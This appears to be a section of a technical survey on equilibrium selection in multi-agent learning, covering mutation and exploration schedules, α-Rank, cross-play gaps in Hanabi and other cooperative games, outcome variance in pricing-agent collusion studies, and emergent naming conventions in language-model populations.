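Random variation in the rate has a smaller effect. *A Note on Varying Mutation Rates in 2 × 2 Coordination Games* (Tieman and Houba, 1998) shows that a model with a constant rate underestimates the time spent at the risk-dominated equilibrium, which is all-A in the stag hunt. With 20 agents, if the rate is 10% in half the rounds and zero in the rest, the population spends about 170 times as much time at all-A as it would at a constant 5%, though this is still less than one ten-millionth of its time.

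### Selection by cooling

Softmax learners can reach all-B without waiting for rare simultaneous mistakes. At a high temperature, the stag hunt has only one rest point, close to an even mix of A and B. If a trainer lowers the temperature slowly, a single policy in self-play follows this rest point as it moves. The probability of A falls from 49% at T = 10 to 40% at T = 2, 20% at T = 1 and 2% at T = 0.5.

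Below the critical temperature of about 0.32, a stable rest point near all-A also exists, but the learner is already very close to all-B by then and stays there as the temperature falls to zero. Starting with more exploration doesn't help the learner reach all-A, because the rest point it follows never rises above one half.

Leonardos and Piliouras tested two exploration schedules on a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs. One started with high exploration and reduced it steadily to zero, while the other started low, rose to a peak and then fell to zero. If either agent's exploration rose high enough, both agents ended at the risk-dominant equilibrium, regardless of where they started or which schedule the other agent used. Agents that began near the better equilibrium did not return to it when exploration stopped.

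They also prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose both players get M if they choose A and 1 if they choose B. If they choose differently, the A player gets 0 and the B player gets M − 0.5. A player who deviates alone loses 0.5 from all-A and 1 from all-B, so B is risk dominant however large M is. A temporary period of high exploration would then reduce each player's payoff from M to 1. In other games, exploration can produce an equally large gain by moving players from a poor equilibrium to a good one that is also risk dominant.

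In Leonardos and Piliouras's simulation of a ten-action potential game, all the learners ended at the game's best outcome once exploration had fallen from its peak to zero. Lowering exploration doesn't guarantee this, even when the players share a reward. Suppose two teammates have three actions each. They both get 10 if both choose the first action, 9 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. Against a teammate who chooses evenly among the three, the first action averages 3.3 and each of the others averages 6, so lowering exploration from that point leads the team away from the first action and to a payoff of 9.

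If the players prefer different equilibria, the order in which they lower their exploration temperatures can determine which one they reach. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 2 at one equilibrium, and they get 5 and 4 at the other. They start near the equilibrium that the second player prefers, with temperatures of about 1 for the first player and 2 for the second. Raising the first player's temperature until only one rest point remains, and then lowering it back to 1, moves both players to the equilibrium that the first prefers.

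If the second player's temperature stays above about 1.44 while the first player cools, the second player's choices are close to random, so the first player follows its own preference. Below that level, the second player's preference prevails. A trainer can therefore choose either equilibrium by holding the second player's temperature above or below that level, cooling the first player completely, and only then cooling the second.

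This method can't select all-A in the stag hunt. Yang and colleagues show that it fails when both players lose less from a mistake at the better equilibrium than at the worse one. A trainer who wants all-A would have to change something else, such as the initial policies or the rewards.

### α-Rank

Selection by rare mutation can also be used to rank trained policies. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) starts from an empirical game and gives each player role its own population of m individuals. Mutation is so rare that a new strategy either takes over its population or dies out before the next mutation occurs. So at almost any time, every individual in a population plays the same strategy, and one strategy per population is enough to describe the state.

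The model is a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. At each step, one population gets a single mutant with a randomly chosen new strategy. If the mutant's payoff exceeds the current strategy's by Δ, it takes over with probability

(1 − e^(−αΔ))/(1 − e^(−mαΔ)).

The parameter α is the strength of selection. When α or Δ is zero, this probability is 1/m, so whether the mutant takes over is purely a matter of chance. When α is large, a better mutant nearly always takes over and a worse one almost never does. Since every state can eventually lead to every other, the populations spend a definite long-run share of their time in each. α-Rank orders the strategy combinations by these shares.

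For the stag hunt with two populations of 50, the formula gives the following results. The last column shows how many mutants appear, on average, before one takes over and the populations leave the A outcome.

| Selection strength α | Both play A | Both play B | One plays each | Mutants before leaving A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.01 | 26% | 42% | 32% | 65 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 99.2% | 0.01% | 1,400 |
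| 1 | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 0% | 3 × 10^21 |

Stronger selection makes the ranking more decisive but also lengthens the time needed to reach the long-run shares, much as a lower mutation rate does in the single-population model. The ranking shows only those shares, so it doesn't reveal that at α = 1, populations starting at A would stay there for any practical length of time. The payoff units also matter, because multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten.

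Equal shares of time can describe different behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, a single population spends a third of its time on each move because it cycles between them. In the battle of the sexes, the populations spend half their time at each of two stable equilibria, and a training run could reach only one of them. The transition probabilities distinguish the two cases, but the ranking alone doesn't.

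For symmetric games, the single-population version of the method compares two strategies only by what they earn against each other, ignoring what each earns against itself. If two A players get 10 each, two B players get 1 each, and mismatched players get nothing, the method gives A and B equal shares. This doesn't matter in a symmetric zero-sum game, where every strategy earns zero against itself.

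Bergin and Lipman's objection also applies to α-Rank, because Omidshafiei and colleagues assume that mutants are equally common in every state. At α = 0.1, the populations spend about 134 times as long at the B outcome as at the A outcome. A would rank first if mutants appeared more than about 134 times as often at B as at A, with equal rates in the mismatched states. The model also doesn't include gradient steps, so a high rank means that a saved policy would do well under copying and rare mutation, but not necessarily that further training would lead to it.

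## Do repeated training runs end in different behaviour?

Repeated training runs often end in different behaviour in cooperative games. Agents from separate runs of the same training can score almost perfectly with their own partners but close to zero when paired with agents from another run. Runs also differ in social dilemmas and pricing games, although pricing agents often stop at points that aren't equilibria. Few experiments have varied the noise in training and counted the outcomes, so the theory of how exploration removes or selects equilibria is still largely untested on neural policies.

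### Good with one partner, bad with another

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) begins with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they earn 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing. This game has 1,023 equilibria, ten of them pure. In 30 runs, agents trained by self-play earned 1 with their own partners. But nothing distinguishes the nine better levers, so two agents from different runs pull the same lever only about one time in nine.

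Other-Play trains an agent with a copy of itself that sees the interchangeable parts of the game under random new labels. Pulling one of the nine better levers then earns 1/9 on average, so the agent learns to pull the lever that pays 0.9, as does every other agent trained this way.

Hu and colleagues also tested Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints to help each other play them in order. The five colours are interchangeable, so a convention that treats each colour differently has 120 equally good versions. Twelve self-play agents (four network designs with three seeds each) averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own partners but 2.52 when paired with agents from different runs (cross-play). One agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play the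 second card".

Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, or to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable. A score of 15.32 is still well below 24, so relabelled colours can't be the only source of rival conventions. For example, agents can agree that a hint of any colour means "play the fifth card".

The gap between the two scores is evidence of several equilibria. In a team game, a pair that scores close to the maximum has little to gain from any change, so it must be close to an equilibrium. If all the runs had reached the same equilibrium, agents could swap partners without losing much.

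A small gap doesn't show that the game has only one equilibrium, because training may always select the same one. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) closed the gap in two-player Hanabi by raising the entropy bonus. Agents trained this way score 24.4 with each other, but *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they average only 11.6 with bots trained on games between humans. Those bots score 23.8 among themselves, so human players have settled on a different convention that works almost as well.

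Chirra and colleagues set the best scores of 2026 on two newer benchmarks, the card game Yokai and the kitchen game Overcooked V2. They asked language models to write policies as computer programs and gave them two hours to test and revise each one in self-play. For Hanabi, they also trained a neural network by self-play while rewarding it for agreeing with a program written this way.

| Game | Training | Score with own partner | Score with other runs |
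|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, two players | Self-play, 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| | Other-Play with card prediction, 2020 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| | Self-play with a larger entropy bonus, 2025 | 24.49 | 24.46 |
| | Self-play guided by a program, 2026 | 24.28 | 24.14 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | Self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| | Program by GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Overcooked V2, one of six kitchens | Self-play, 2025 | 154 | −55 |
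| | Program by GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 138 | 137 |

Rival equilibria may still exist despite these programs' high cross-play scores. Chirra and colleagues told the models to write for unknown partners, and all runs of a model share the same pretraining. When asked to maximise self-play scores instead, stronger models produced larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. Written instructions can also select an equilibrium. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 in Hanabi with a bot that follows a published set of human conventions, and 20.3 after reading a description of those conventions.

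### Other causes of poor cross-play

Poor training can also lower cross-play scores. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 176 Other-Play policies for Yokai in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using 22 versions of the code with eight seeds each. They discarded half the versions because the agents scored badly even with their own partners. One of the remaining versions still had three noticeably weak seeds out of eight. Three weak agents take part in 18 of the 28 possible pairings, so they can make a method's seeds look incompatible with one another.

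Differences in code mattered little among the versions kept, with cross-play scores averaging 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions. The scores also fell into clusters, which the average doesn't show. An average of half the maximum could mean that all pairs coordinate partially, or that half the pairs share a convention and the rest fail completely.

A policy can also be brittle, failing in situations its own partner never creates. *OvercookedV2* (2025) tests this by training agents from a wider range of game states. In one kitchen of the original Overcooked game, this almost closed the gap between scores with training partners and scores with new ones, so the gap there came mostly from agents meeting states they hadn't trained on. Most of the original kitchens have few alternative conventions.

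Training on a wider range of states helps less in the new kitchens, which require more coordination. In one of them, where agents have to form a convention during play, it reduces the gap between self-play and cross-play only from 226 points to 216, so rival conventions are the more likely explanation there. In an easier kitchen, the gap falls from 136 to 58, so brittleness accounts for over half of it.

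### Sorting the outcomes

A cross-play score shows that runs differ, but not how many kinds of outcome there are. *PopGen* (2026) counts them directly in a game where agents have to meet at one of four landmarks. Across five groups of four self-play runs, the average was 2.8 different landmarks per group. One group covered all four landmarks, and another went to the same landmark in every run.

Four runs that each chose a landmark at random would cover 2.7 landmarks on average, which is close to the average that the paper presents as a collapse onto a few conventions. The group that agreed completely is more unusual, but random choice would still produce at least one such group in about 8% of experiments of this size.

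Small samples also miss outcomes. If a fifth of runs end in a particular outcome, four seeds will miss it 41% of the time. It takes 59 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in one run in twenty.

The number of outcomes also depends on how finely one sorts behaviour. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compares five separately trained models, one category of convention at a time. The models largely agreed on the common conventions, and every large disagreement was in a category that covered less than 1% of plays, so one could reasonably count these runs as one outcome or as five.

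### Social dilemmas and prices

*SocialJax* (2025) describes a sequential social dilemma as a game in which agents play over many steps and each policy counts as cooperation or defection according to its effect on the group. Researchers usually report the average reward over seeds in such games, but that average can be the same whether all agents cooperate half the time in every run or cooperate fully in only half the runs.

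Outcomes are easier to classify in simpler games. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) pairs standard learning agents and simulated humans, some of whom are loss-averse, in a stag hunt whose mixed equilibrium has each player choosing stag half the time. Pairs of standard agents settled on hare, the worse outcome, in every setting. Most pairings with a simulated human settled on stag, but one settled on hare and one on the mixed equilibrium. Neither action is risk dominant, so a learner that starts out equally likely to choose either one is on the boundary between stag and hare, where small differences between learning rules can decide the outcome.

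The largest samples come from pricing studies. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents that set prices for competing firms. The pairs' prices averaged 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the price at the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 1 is the monopoly price. About 60% of the pairs ended at fixed prices and the rest in repeating cycles.

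When the researchers forced one agent to undercut for a single period, the other cut its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and 98% of pairs later returned to their old prices or cycle. In 1,023 pairs, at least one agent could have earned more by switching to its exact best reply, though the gain may be small in some pairs. A list of the game's exact equilibria would therefore have missed almost every outcome, even though the agents' behaviour looks like an equilibrium in which firms punish undercutting to deter it.

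*Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine from spurious collusion, a distinction that fits this result. Collusion is genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if the agents haven't discovered that undercutting would be profitable. Spurious collusion isn't an equilibrium, so more exploration should remove it.

Evidence on the effect of exploration is mixed. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learners with enough ε-greedy exploration did not collude at all. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports profits of 65% to 90% of the best collusive outcome across a range of learning and exploration settings. It also sorts runs by pricing pattern and maps how often each pattern occurs. When firms place a medium weight on future profits, two patterns compete, one with a rigid price and one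 in which prices move against demand.

Collusive pricing also shows a cross-play gap. According to *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), earlier experiments found that collusive pricing gave way to competition when agents met opponents from outside their training. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a language model with a Q-learner in two conditions of ten runs each. The language model tried to establish high prices, but no run reached sustained collusion. Results also vary between runs of more modern methods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that deep reinforcement learning reached collusion faster than Q-learning, but only in some runs.

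### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports up to 40 runs of a naming game with each of four language models. In each round, two agents chosen at random from 24 each pick a name, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds and doesn't know that it belongs to a population. The agents' weights stay fixed, so they don't train, but their behaviour adapts through this memory.

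With two names, Q and M, every run reached a consensus. The researchers call the more frequent winner the strong name. They then started populations at each consensus and added agents that always used the other name, to find how many were needed to change the convention.

| Model | Runs won by the strong and weak names | Agents needed to overturn the strong name | Agents needed to overturn the weak name |
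|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 and 0 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 and 0 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 and 14 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 and 4 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

All four models chose the two names about equally often before they had any memory. The bias arises from how agents respond to their first few rounds. After a Llama 3.1 agent tries one name and then the other and fails to match both times, it returns to its first choice 85% of the time if that was M, but only 45% if it was Q. Asymmetries like this accumulate as agents interact.

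The two Llama 3 models have the same 40-to-0 record for different reasons. For Llama 3.1, the weak convention is unstable, and populations that start with it abandon it without outside pressure. For Llama 3, both conventions are stable when undisturbed, but populations that start without memories always reach the same one, like learners that start with even odds in the stag hunt. Claude's 26-to-14 split is weaker evidence of a bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

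In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the population size. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible memory, which let them simulate large populations without querying the model. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the share of runs that ended at the strong word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. Early chance events can decide the outcome in a small group but average out in a large one. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

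For some pairs of words, both conventions remained stable as the population approached infinity, so larger populations reached fewer outcomes even though just as many were stable. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied how agents respond to the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. As group size increased, the pull of the majority stayed the same or grew and the agents' own bias shrank, which makes it easier for a large group to keep whichever opinion it already holds.

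In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language model agents play a game in which they could donate resources to each other. After each of ten generations, the top half survived and their advice shaped the strategies of new agents. Cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, decreased among GPT-4o agents and didn't reliably increase among Gemini 1.5 agents. Results also differed strikingly between runs of the same model.

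Selection may not be the cause of a rise in cooperation. If a model tends to make strategies more cooperative when it revises them, cooperation would rise even if survival were random. In the Price equation, this change would count as transmission. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) therefore adds a control without selection to its evolutionary experiment. Experiments that copy neural policies would need the same control.

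### Differences of style in chess

In zero-sum games, by contrast, equilibria are interchangeable, so runs can differ without harming play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compares four AlphaZero runs with different seeds in the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Each run settled on one of two main replies for Black, the Berlin defence or a pawn move to a6. According to the paper, there is no major theoretical difference between the two replies.

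This is consistent with the runs being equally strong but differing in style, although it covers only one opening and four seeds. Counting outcomes in a zero-sum game requires comparing the agents' moves, not just their match results, because two equally strong agents score about the same against each other whether or not they favour the same moves.

### Varying the noise

Forkel and colleagues ran the clearest experiments on exploration. In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight on the entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.5 to 24.5 with almost no loss in self-play. With four players, it rose from 0.3 to 24.1. They used only four seeds per setting. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) compared the same two weights with five seeds each and found that the larger one often led runs to the same strategy.

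Forkel and colleagues also prove that in any cooperative game, learning with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every choice converges to the same policy from every start if the entropy weight is high enough. They illustrate this with a two-player game with three actions. Both players get 2 if they both pick action 1 or both pick action 2, and −2 if one picks action 1 and the other action 2. If either picks action 3, both get 1. They trained five seeds at each of six entropy weights between 0.4 and 1.4. The runs stopped favouring action 1 or action 2 at a weight somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2.

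The softmax theory predicts this threshold. Let a be the probability of action 1, and also of action 2, at the rest point that treats them equally. Action 3 has a payoff of 1 there and the others have a payoff of 1 − 2a, so a/(1 − 2a) = e^(−2a/T). If a partner moves a small probability δ from action 2 to action 1, the payoff of action 1 becomes 8δ higher than that of action 2, and a softmax learner responds by moving 4aδ/T in the same direction. This response is larger than δ, so the shift grows, if T is below 4a. Substituting T = 4a into the equation gives a threshold of T ≈ 1.10, which agrees with the experiment.

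At that threshold, the policy picks action 3 about 45% of the time and earns 0.7 on average. If the agent afterwards always took its most probable action, it would pick action 3 every time and earn 1. Switching to the most probable action accounts for much of the success of high exploration in Hanabi and Overcooked, but it can't recover a strategy that the agents never learned. In Yokai, runs agreed only when exploration was so high that the agents learned almost nothing.

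This small game comes close to a proper test of the theory, but five seeds are too few to measure how often each outcome occurs. There seem to be no experiments that vary the rate of mutation, or of the random perturbations in population-based training, and count the outcomes.

The stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2 would make a good first test. A single softmax policy plays itself at a fixed temperature T, and each run starts with a probability of A drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A run should end near all-A only if it starts above the unstable rest point, which gives these predictions:

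| Temperature T | Starting probability needed to reach A | Runs ending near all-A | Probability of A in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 31% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 27% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 19% | 94% |
| 0.35 | none | 0% | none |

About 200 seeds per temperature would be enough to distinguish 31% from 19%, but distinguishing 31% from 27% would take about 1,900. The experimenter could then replace the single probability with a neural network while keeping the same starting distribution, so any change in the frequencies would have to come from the network or how it learns. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) predicts how the number of stable equilibria varies with exploration and the weight on future rewards in a harder case, a social dilemma where the players' actions change the environment.

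Training on random team games would test the equilibrium counts themselves. With ten strategies per player, such a game has 5.3 pure equilibria on average, and a computer can list them before training begins. The experimenter would then count how many of these equilibria 200 training runs reach as exploration increases.

A separate test is to start every run at a known equilibrium and record how long it stays there, as *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) does with pairs of learning agents. At a temperature of 0.01 and the slowest learning rate, only 11 of 200 pairs were at the equilibrium at every check over 8,000 rounds. At a temperature of 0.25, learning ten times more slowly raised the median time before leaving from 100 rounds to 800, roughly what a steady drift would produce. If rare runs of bad luck had driven the pairs out, slower learning would have averaged out the luck and delayed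 their leaving much more. Exploration seems to have moved or removed the rest point in this experiment, so the pairs could leave without the rare coincidences that the theory of stochastic stability depends on.
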